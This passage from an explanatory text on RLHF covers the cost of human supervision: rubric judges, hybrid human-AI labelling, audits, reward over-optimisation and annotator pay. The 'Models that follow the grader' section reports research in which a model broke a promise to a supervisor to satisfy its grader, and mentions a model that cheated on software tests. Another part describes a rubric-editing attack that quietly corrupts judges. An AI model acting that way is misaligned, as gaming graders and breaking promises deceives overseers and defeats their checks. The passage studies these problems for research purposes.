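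They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 3,500 medical questions from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published with rubrics written by physicians. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o mini marked them, and the policy learned from the marks using group relative policy optimisation. The table gives scores on 1,000 other HealthBench questions.

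| What the policy learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from a judge with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Marks from a judge with an expert reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote unaided | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

A model could therefore write useful rubrics, especially when it had a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that human expertise matters, but their employer, Scale AI, sells human data and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. A bigger weakness is that GPT-4o mini graded both the training answers and the final test, so a policy that exploited its mistakes would have scored higher on both.

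Other evidence supports keeping experts involved. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated generated rubrics for AI agents 0.2 to 0.4 points below expert-designed ones on a five-point scale. The generated rubrics sometimes missed unusual cases, such as a website asking the agent to prove that it is human. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models given only the question failed to reproduce the detailed clinical criteria in physicians' rubrics.

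Such gaps matter in training because a policy can exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of a missing criterion that leaves a factual error unchecked and a vague one that lets a wrong answer pass. A bad rubric can be worse than none. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6 to 42.9 per cent. *Rubricon* (2026) recommends that experts always review and improve generated rubrics, which still takes far less time than writing them from scratch.

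### Verifiable rewards

A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a reward is a rubric with a single criterion, which a program can apply without judgement. A program can check any number of attempts at a mathematics problem against one stored answer, as in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero.

People still have to find suitable problems, establish the correct answers, and write tests that are hard to cheat. A proof checker needs no stored answer, but someone must check that the formal statement means what people intended. If nobody has worked out the answers, the developer needs another source of labels.

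### How closely AI judges match people

Researchers can compare AI judges with physicians using HealthBench, which includes a large set of medical answers that two to five physicians each marked as meeting or not meeting a criterion. Agreement is measured by an F1 score that weights "met" and "not met" equally and reaches 1 when all the verdicts match. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against individual physicians, higher than the 0.672 physicians scored against one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) used a much smaller part of the data and found that physicians scored higher (0.728) than AI graders (0.667 to 0.674).

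An AI judge can therefore agree with a physician about as often as another physician would. But physicians often disagree on these questions, so that level of agreement doesn't mean the judge is right.

Labels also have to be useful for training, and the evidence on this is less favourable to AI judges working alone. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a small, carefully checked dataset and then added more comparisons. When language models alone filtered the new comparisons, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance, compared with 2.3 points when people filtered them.

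Giving annotators more help also made a large difference. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Those who also had notes on what a good answer needed improved it by 1.1 points, and those who had search engines and AI assistants as well improved it by 3.2. The better judgements presumably took longer, so developers who save money by asking people less often may find it worth spending some of that money on each judgement.

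### How developers mix the two

*Futures of the data foundry business model*, an essay in the AI training newsletter Interconnects, reported that around the time of Meta's Llama 3.1 models in 2024, leading laboratories were buying fewer human-written instructions but still needed people for preferences and evaluation. It described the most advanced methods as "locked behind closed doors", though DeepSeek later published the mixture of automatic checks and AI judgements it used for R1.

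Skywork AI, the company behind Liu and colleagues' work, has published a more detailed account of mixing human and AI labels. It collected 40 million comparisons from public sources and processed them in two stages. In the first, people carefully checked a small set. Language models then labelled many more, using similar human-checked examples as a guide, and the company trained a reward model on the AI labels. It used the human labels to find the reward model's errors, and concentrated on similar cases in the next round. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons. In the second stage, reward models and AI judges filtered the rest with no further human labels.

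The final dataset had 26 million comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on it averaged 85.8 per cent on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model averaged 73.8 per cent with 70 billion parameters. Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons in an earlier test had brought no improvement, so the filtering was essential.

### Sending only the hard cases to people

A textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a simple division of labour in which people label the difficult cases and a model labels the rest. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) adapts this approach to groups whose members want different things, spending a limited budget for human feedback on selected comparisons. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, treat a related problem statistically, dividing a fixed budget between correct labels and human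 preferences over AI outputs to make the final estimate as precise as possible.

The difficulty is finding the cases that the AI judge got wrong without checking them all. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to look for them. GPT-4o first labelled every comparison, and a reward model learned from those labels. A reward model fits common patterns more easily than scattered mistakes, so a label that it still disagrees with after training is suspicious. The method therefore sorts the comparisons by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's label:

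- Where support is strong, it keeps the label.
- Where the reward model strongly favours the other answer, it reverses the label automatically.
- Just above that point, where the reward model disagrees less strongly, people decide.

The reward model then trains again, with each human label repeated four times so that the AI labels don't outweigh the human ones, and the process repeats. People labelled 6 per cent of a dialogue dataset (roughly 9,700 comparisons) and 7 per cent of a dataset of summaries (roughly 6,500).

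| | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy of the reward model after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Policy's win rate, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Policy's win rate, same number of human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Policy's win rate, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Policy's win rate, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

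The win rates are against a model trained only by imitation, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The "human" labels came from existing datasets, and Xu and colleagues altered them before the experiment. They trained a reward model on the complete set of human labels, reversed those that differed from its predictions (25 per cent for dialogue and 20 per cent for summaries), and treated the altered labels as the truth. The altered labels did train a better policy than the originals, so many of the reversals were probably corrections. But they also matched what a reward model can easily learn, which made them easier for another reward model to predict. A developer starting without human labels could not have prepared them this way.

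### Buying answers to mathematics problems

In May 2026, Wang, Lu and colleagues, in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, applied the same idea to verifiable rewards. If nobody has the correct answer to a problem, the policy can attempt it several times and treat its most common answer as correct. This works at first, but whenever that answer is wrong, training makes it more common, and eventually performance collapses.

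The CARE method obtains correct answers for 20 per cent of the problems. One small classifier uses the policy's attempts to predict whether the majority answer is right. If it probably is, the policy trains on it. For the other problems, a second classifier estimates how much the correct answer would affect training. CARE obtains the answers with the largest estimated effect and drops the remaining problems.

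Suppose five of a policy's eight attempts at a problem give 12 and three give 15. If the correct answer is 15, training on the majority answer would reward every wrong attempt and penalise every right one. If the correct answer is 20, all eight attempts are wrong, so training on the correct answer would leave no attempt to reinforce. By Wang and colleagues' measure, the majority answer distorts training twice as much in the first case, so paying for the correct answer is more worthwhile in that case.

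The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% correct answers, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% correct answers, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All correct answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

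Correct answers for a random fifth of the problems brought almost no benefit, because wrong majority answers to the other problems still did harm. CARE recovered most of the gain from having correct answers to every problem, partly by discarding unreliable problems. The correct answers came from an existing dataset, so the experiment didn't measure the cost of having people work them out.

### Errors that do not average out

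Suppose confident and cautious answers are equally good. A judge that makes only random mistakes will prefer each style about half the time, and over 10,000 comparisons the confident style will almost certainly win within a percentage point or so of 50 per cent. If the judge instead picks the confident answer regardless of its content in one comparison out of ten, the confident style wins 55 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to these comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model will score confident answers about 0.2 points higher. A million more labels from the same judge would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the correct value of zero.

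As a rule of thumb, the textbook describes human labels as "high-noise and low-bias". Different people make different mistakes, many of which cancel out, while a single AI judge can make the same mistake in every label. People can also share errors, as when Anthropic's earlier workers made choices that rewarded evasive answers.

Lee and colleagues found that the order of two answers affected which one the AI judge preferred, especially when the judge was a smaller model, so they showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Other biases are harder to cancel. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), an AI judge with its first set of rubrics scored a model's scientific writing 4.2 points above that of human experts. Some criteria rewarded sections that restated material from the whole paper, and so penalised experts for leaving detail out on purpose. After another model repeatedly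 revised the judge's instructions using examples of expert writing, the judge put the experts 2.76 points ahead on papers that were not used for the revisions.

AI judges also differ in strictness. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a judge trained to match physicians, for all 11 models tested. Applying a constant correction to a judge's scores may not be enough, because *MeditronFO* found Gemma more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a particular conversation but stricter on general ones.

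Chen and colleagues separate biases that come from the judging model, such as a preference for its own writing, from biases that come from the form it fills in, such as the order of the criteria. The two kinds of bias need separate fixes. They also describe an attack in which small, natural-looking edits to a rubric lowered a judge's accuracy in a chosen subject by up to 27.9 per cent while its ordinary benchmark scores held steady. If a developer trains a policy on the resulting labels, restoring the old rubric does not undo the effect on the policy.

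### What an audit can establish

A developer can measure an AI judge's error rate by having people check a random sample of its verdicts. If m checks find that a share p of the verdicts are right, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / m)

| Checks | Margin for a judge that is 90% accurate | Human time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 8 hours |
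| 400 | ±2.9 points | 33 hours |
| 1,600 | ±1.5 points | 133 hours |

With 400 checks, the judge's accuracy is therefore probably between 87 and 93 per cent. The margin of error hardly depends on the total number of labels, so 400 checks are about as informative for a million labels as for 20,000, which can keep audits inexpensive. But at that accuracy, between 70,000 and 130,000 of a million labels would be wrong.

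The judge's average accuracy can also hide a serious fault. Suppose the judge approves every answer that cites an invented source, and 1 per cent of answers cite one. A sample of 400 answers would contain about four of these, which would barely change the measured accuracy. Training could nevertheless make such answers common. The developer should also check a sample of the highest-scoring answers and repeat the audit as the policy changes.

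Checkers make mistakes too. If a judge and a checker are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82 per cent of cases, so the judge will look worse than it is. If they make exactly the same errors, they will always agree and the audit will find no errors. A second checker helps when errors are independent. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians graded the same 911 items, and their disagreements were settled to reach the final verdicts. Detecting shared errors requires a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory test or the outcome of a case.

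Audits of AI judges vary a lot. *R2-Write* (2026) had three experts review AI judges' marks on 100 pieces of writing and record whether they agreed with the scores and reasoning. Seeing the judge's reasoning first may have made them more likely to agree. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested an AI grader on 3,000 HealthBench items that physicians had already marked, then used GPT-4.1 to grade the medical summaries that Google shows above its search results. This sample was much larger, but it consisted of chatbot answers, and a grader may be less accurate on search summaries.

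### Less supervision, or supervision of another kind

Writing the 100 rubrics in the example took 200 hours. Four audits of 400 verdicts would add 133 hours, for a total of 333, compared with 83,000 hours for judging every answer. AI judges and automatic checks therefore reduce the hours of human work by a factor of about 250, and those hours would hardly grow if the policy wrote ten times as many answers.

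AI judgements and automatic checks may only shift human work rather than reduce it, because the work that remains can require more expertise. Almost anyone can compare two chat replies, but only a specialist can write a medical rubric or check whether an AI judge applied it properly. Rubrics also need updating. Chen and colleagues note that once a policy meets most of the criteria, the rubric no longer separates good answers from excellent ones, so a person or a model has to write new criteria. If a model writes them, people have more to audit.

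A rubric is also a hand-written reward, although it can express much richer criteria than a formula because a language model interprets it. It works only to the extent that experts can describe what they are looking for. Chen and colleagues cite a study of expert legal work in which rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.908 for direct comparisons. For work like that, replacing comparisons with rubrics saves the lawyers' time but loses most of their judgement about quality.

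## Optimising a reward learned from few judgements

A reward model that predicts people's choices well can still train a policy towards the wrong behaviour, because training favours whatever the model scores highest, which may be behaviour nobody has judged.

This example is adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A policy has three possible answers to a prompt. It has a 49 per cent chance of giving a good answer, with a true quality of 0.9, the same chance of giving a mediocre one, with a quality of 0.6, and a 2 per cent chance of giving a long apology, with a quality of 0.4. The learned reward gives 60 per cent of its weight to true quality and 40 per cent to a spurious bonus that only the apology receives, so the good answer scores 0.54, the mediocre one 0.36 and the apology 0.64.

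This reward scores the better answer higher in 92 per cent of pairs of different answers from the policy, because few pairs include the apology. The table shows what happens when training finds the best policy for this reward with a strong penalty for drifting (β = 0.1) and with a weak one (β = 0.02).

| | Starting policy | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| Mediocre answer | 49% | 13% | 0% |
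| Apology | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average learned reward | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Average true quality | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation helps, since it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Strong optimisation makes the model usually answer with the apology. The learned reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that number will think the model is still improving. Researchers use *over-optimisation* to mean raising the reward model's score until true quality stops rising or starts to fall. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores.

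Benchmarks for reward models may not reveal the problem. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar accuracy on three standard benchmarks. The same policy kept improving when trained on one but collapsed when trained on the other, although the reward rose steadily in both runs. According to *RewardBench 2*, benchmark accuracy predicts performance better when the reward model only picks the best of several answers from an unchanged policy.

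### How true quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every version of every policy would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the large one to check whether the answers had really improved.

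They measured how far a policy had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. One way to move is *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n, so 10 answers give a d of about 1.2 and 1,000 answers about 2.4. The other way is reinforcement learning. The gain in true reward followed a different formula for each:

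best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a is the rate at which quality improves with distance, and b is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/2b, with a gain of a²/4b. For reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The values in this table are illustrative and all use a = 1.

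| Method | b | Distance at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Best-of-n | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

With best-of-n, doubling b halves both the safe distance and the gain. Reaching a distance of 2.5 takes about 1,400 answers to each prompt, and reaching 5 would take about 200 billion, so with b = 0.1 a developer would run out of computing power long before quality fell. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and a wrong estimate of b can turn an expected gain into a loss. A developer who stops at d = 20, expecting b to be 0.25, gains 5 if the estimate is right, but the formula gives a loss of 10 if b is 0.5.

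Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000.

Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not. Above the threshold, more comparisons raised the peak and reduced the decline after it, though the team found no simple formula for this. Larger reward models also did better with the same 90,000 comparisons, and b changed smoothly with their size. A developer can therefore get more from existing judgements by training a larger reward model.

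A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy gained less because it started out better.

In the experiment, the large model's verdicts were correct by definition, so the results don't show what happens when judges choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

### Why it falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model would not by itself make true quality fall. Suppose the learned reward equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Picking answers with high scores then selects equally for quality and for errors that raise the score. Half of every rise in the score is therefore a rise in true quality, so more optimisation still helps.

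Quality falls when the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from what people have judged. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if longer answers were always better in the judged examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful, and the policy will keep producing longer answers.

The rise and fall in quality is therefore common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. Other errors can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

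Later work found the same rise and fall in the true score in other settings. Direct preference optimisation trains no separate reward model, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted its results. Scoring with rubrics doesn't prevent the decline either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on rubric scores for medical questions and tested it on a harder medical test. The policy's true score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps. By step 600 it had fallen, while the score from the training judge had risen to 72 per cent.

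### How far a fixed set of comparisons can go

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied a formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Write M for that number and K for the KL divergence that the developer allows. The best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

If K is much smaller than log M, the developer is wasting information in the comparisons, and if it is much larger, the policy is moving further than they can guide it. The safe amount of drift therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, which allows 50 per cent more drift and, ignoring constants, 22 per cent more gain.

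They tested the effect of M with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. For their smallest reward model, the formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the best true score, against 57 per cent for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the general pattern of rapidly diminishing returns.

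The proof assumes that the developer chooses which pairs to label before learning anything about their quality. It therefore doesn't cover a developer who trains for a while and then asks for judgements of the new policy's answers.

### Buying fresh judgements

Collecting new human feedback on the current policy's outputs addresses the problem most directly, as the endless rallies in Pong suggested in 2017. Once people have judged some of the apologies, a retrained reward model can stop overrating them.

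Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same after each retraining and that the distances add up. If a policy covers distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gain increases by b × d × log k. The table uses a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 10, and an assumed 1,000 comparisons per stage, each taking one minute.

| Stages | Gain | Comparisons | Human time |
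|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2,000 | 33 hours |
| 4 | 7.7 | 4,000 | 67 hours |
| 8 | 9.4 | 8,000 | 133 hours |

Each doubling of the human time adds about 1.7. Gao and colleagues expected this pattern to stop holding once the stages became too short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using small models and a simulated judge. They ran four rounds, each with preferences on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the true score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even beyond that point, but some over-optimisation remained. Most methods improved little after the third round.

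Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest batch. Restarting the policy from its original version in every round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. This is a reason to collect fresh judgements before quality falls.

### Pessimistic rewards

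A developer can also make better use of the judgements already collected. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained an ensemble of five reward models. The policy then earned either the lowest of the five scores or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement:

reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose the five models score two answers as follows, and λ is 0.5.

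| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 4, 4, 3, 4, −1 | 2.8 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Good answer | 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.1 |

The plain average still favours the apology, but both pessimistic rewards favour the good answer.

Coste and colleagues made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n, both pessimistic rewards eliminated over-optimisation and improved the final result by up to about 75 per cent over a single reward model. With reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rewards reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for drifting removed the rest.

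This remedy needs no extra human time, only the computing power to train and run five reward models. But it works only when the models disagree. If the original comparisons led all five to overrate apologies, the lowest score would still be too high, and only new evidence could correct it.

### Staying close and stopping early

A strong penalty on drift from the starting policy can limit how much the policy improves. Coste and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.01 with their ensemble of reward models. With a single reward model they needed 0.2, and the policy ended up noticeably worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not raise true quality at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy settle sooner, much like ending training early.

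Stopping training early works if the developer knows when quality peaks, but the reward model's score can't show this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends checking the final system with human judgements kept out of training.

Such checks can take as much human time as providing the training labels. In the DeepMind experiment on efficient exploration, Asghari and colleagues saved the conventionally trained policy at regular intervals and kept the version that did best on 1,000 test prompts. Over the course of 200,000 comparisons, they tested about 20 versions, which took about 20,000 verdicts. Their most efficient algorithm needed fewer comparisons than that for its entire training. A simulated judge gave the verdicts, but a person taking a minute over each would have needed about 330 hours. A developer could reduce this number by testing only a few versions, but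 might miss the best one.

### Models that follow the grader

These remedies all address errors in the reward. But a policy might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its *grader* rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever process scores the policy's outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this strategy *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developers' wishes whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

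The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got round this by changing what a model had learned about its grader:

1. They used a language model to generate thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company style guides. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards a particular coding style and users prefer the opposite style.
2. They trained one copy of the model on those documents, and another on a set with the two preferences swapped.
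3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the style.

If the first copy uses the style much more often than the second, the grader's preference has more influence than the users'. The documents have to describe the two preferences as conflicting, because a model given only information about the grader might infer that users share its preference and adopt the style to please them.

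The team ran this test on o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, at four stages of a training run before any safety training. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model at later stages more often chose the grader's preferred style when it conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with a fictional EU law. Its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

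The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents described | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
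| Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other version when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, but much less honest when they described one that rewards results.

To check the method, the team trained other models to please one known party. The method usually identified that party, but it did poorly with a model trained to please users. In a model that had learned to cheat on software tests during training by Redwood Research, a safety research group, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. But the main result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the trend was weaker on some tests. The run focused on capabilities, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of training on human comparisons.

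The study adds a difficulty that a more accurate reward model might not remove. If judges reward honesty, a reward-seeking model will be honest whenever it appears that they are judging, and it will earn the same marks as a model that is honest anyway. Another 10,000 judgements of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, just as no amount of similar data can distinguish some rewards. Penalising the lapses that judges do catch may only teach the model more exactly what they reward. The developer needs another kind of evidence, from cases where the grader's preference and the developer's conflict. Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for this evidence during training as well as after release. Their own test is demanding, since measuring the coding styles at each stage took 36 separately trained copies of the model.

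### A running expense

In the table-clearing example, the developer paid for supervision once. That works only while the policy stays near behaviour that people have judged. Suppose a batch of m judgements supports a distance s, and training has to cover a total distance D. The number of judgements is then

n = m × D / s

If the safe distance is 2.5 and the total distance is 10, training takes four batches of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons for training and 400 for checking in each batch, people make 5,600 judgements, which cost about $1,900 at one minute each and $20 an hour. Doubling the total distance doubles the cost, even if the task, the judges and their pay stay the same.

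Under Gao and colleagues' assumptions, each batch adds the same gain this way, but Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that later batches add less. Collecting all the comparisons in advance looks even worse. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, again leaving out constants, doubling the gain from 10,000 stored comparisons would take 10,000 trillion. All three studies took their labels from simulated judges, so nobody yet knows the rates for people. Until someone measures them, a developer has to find s for each system by asking people whether the latest version is better than the one before.

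## How the cost grows with more capable systems

In 2017, comparing two Atari clips took a person under four seconds and cost less than a cent. More capable systems can raise every term in C = n × t × w because they behave in ways people have not judged before, their work takes longer to check, and fewer people know enough to spot its mistakes.

### How many judgements developers collect

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons, for a total of between 200,000 and 1.2 million. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that a year later Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for its chat models. Meta's examples were also about three times as long as those in Anthropic's earlier helpfulness data, so people had more to read for each judgement.

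The largest totals since then come from judgements that researchers did not have to buy. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. Skywork AI's 26 million comparisons also came from public collections.

| Year | Project | Judgements | Main source |
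|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | One Atari game | 5,500 comparisons | Contractors |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | 33,000 rankings | Contractors |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | 1.4 million comparisons | Hired annotators |
| 2025 | WorldPM | 15 million comparisons | Forum votes |
| 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million comparisons | Public datasets, filtered mostly by AI |

Meta needed so many comparisons partly because its model kept improving. It collected them in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the model with reinforcement learning. Before training each new version, it gathered fresh comparisons of answers from the latest one.

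The pairs also became harder to judge, because two answers from a good model are often close in quality. Meta's annotators recorded how much better the preferred answer was, and the reward model for helpfulness did much worse on the close pairs.

| Annotator's rating of the preferred answer | How often the reward model agreed |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
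| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

Annotators agreed with one another less on close pairs too, so a developer needs more such judgements to learn the same amount.

Demonstrations lost their value sooner than comparisons did. Meta stopped collecting written answers at 27,540 because it found that tens of thousands were enough for good results. Its researchers compared 180 of the written answers with the model's own and found that the model's were often just as good, which suggested shifting annotators' effort to comparing model answers.

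### What more judgements buy

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, but slowly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic fitted a rough formula to its helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling the data adds about one percentage point and doubling the model's size adds half a point. Raising accuracy from 72 to 80 per cent with data alone would take about 17 million comparisons. The formula ignores the ceiling that disagreement between people puts on accuracy, and Anthropic found no such simple pattern when it trained on comparisons of summaries. Meta's reward models were still improving at the largest amount of data it had.

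A better reward model does not guarantee a much better policy. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models to test the effect of adding data, computing power or model size. They concluded that RLHF benefits less from scale than pretraining does. This does not show that extra human preferences are nearly worthless, because the experiments did not test that.

The weak returns came from adding prompts for the policy to train on, which need no human labels. With more than 200,000 prompts, scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly and then levelled off, although the learned reward kept rising. More data did help the reward model. In a test on 11,000 mathematics problems, it got better at picking correct solutions when it trained on more problems or on more solutions to each, and new problems helped more than extra solutions. The labels in this test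 recorded only whether a solution was correct, so the result may not apply to matters of taste.

More worryingly, Hou and colleagues found that a larger policy gained less from reinforcement learning. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average reasoning score improved by 4.4 per cent for a policy of 9 billion parameters, but by only 1.9 per cent for one of 200 billion. They suspect errors in the reward model, though a stronger policy may also have less left to gain. If errors are the main reason, developers have to keep improving the reward model as policies grow just to get the same benefit.

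Later studies also found limits to what more data can achieve. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance fell when the researchers raised the share of newly collected prompts from 10 per cent to 20 or 50 per cent, which they took as a sign that good prompts are scarce. Aouad and colleagues used simulated preferences and added enough noise to change a third of the labels. They found that the best achievable gain still grew very slowly with the number of comparisons. By their formula, going from 33,000 comparisons to Llama 2's 1.4 million would raise that gain by about 17 per cent.

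The forum votes allow a test with real human preferences on a much larger scale. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on them, and the benefit depended on what they measured:

- All the models got steadily better at detecting answers that were well written but irrelevant, incomplete or wrong.
- On questions with a definite answer, mainly the larger models improved.
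- On subjective preferences, more data brought no clear improvement at any size.

The researchers think style explains part of the last result. With more training, length and presentation influenced the models less, but some of the tests favour longer or richer answers. A flat score could therefore mean that the model no longer had the judges' bias toward such answers.

The votes also made paid labels more effective. Reward models that trained on the votes first did better after further training on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 human comparisons, and the improvement was larger with fewer comparisons. Choosing questions well and using AI judges can reduce the number of paid labels too, so n is probably the easiest of the three terms to control.

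### What an expert's hour costs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of $2 to $5 for each ordinary comparison, with three annotators per pair and a final dataset of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. That comes to between $200,000 and $2.5 million if every pair is kept. But the handbook recommends discarding pairs on which fewer than 70 per cent of annotators agree. With three annotators, only unanimous verdicts pass, because a two-to-one split is 67 per cent agreement. If each annotator is right 84 per cent of the time, as estimated earlier for InstructGPT's contractors, about 40 per cent of the pairs are discarded and each remaining one costs two-thirds more.

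Specialists cost far more. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. At that rate, an hour of a physicist's time costs about 23,000 times as much as one of the Atari comparisons.

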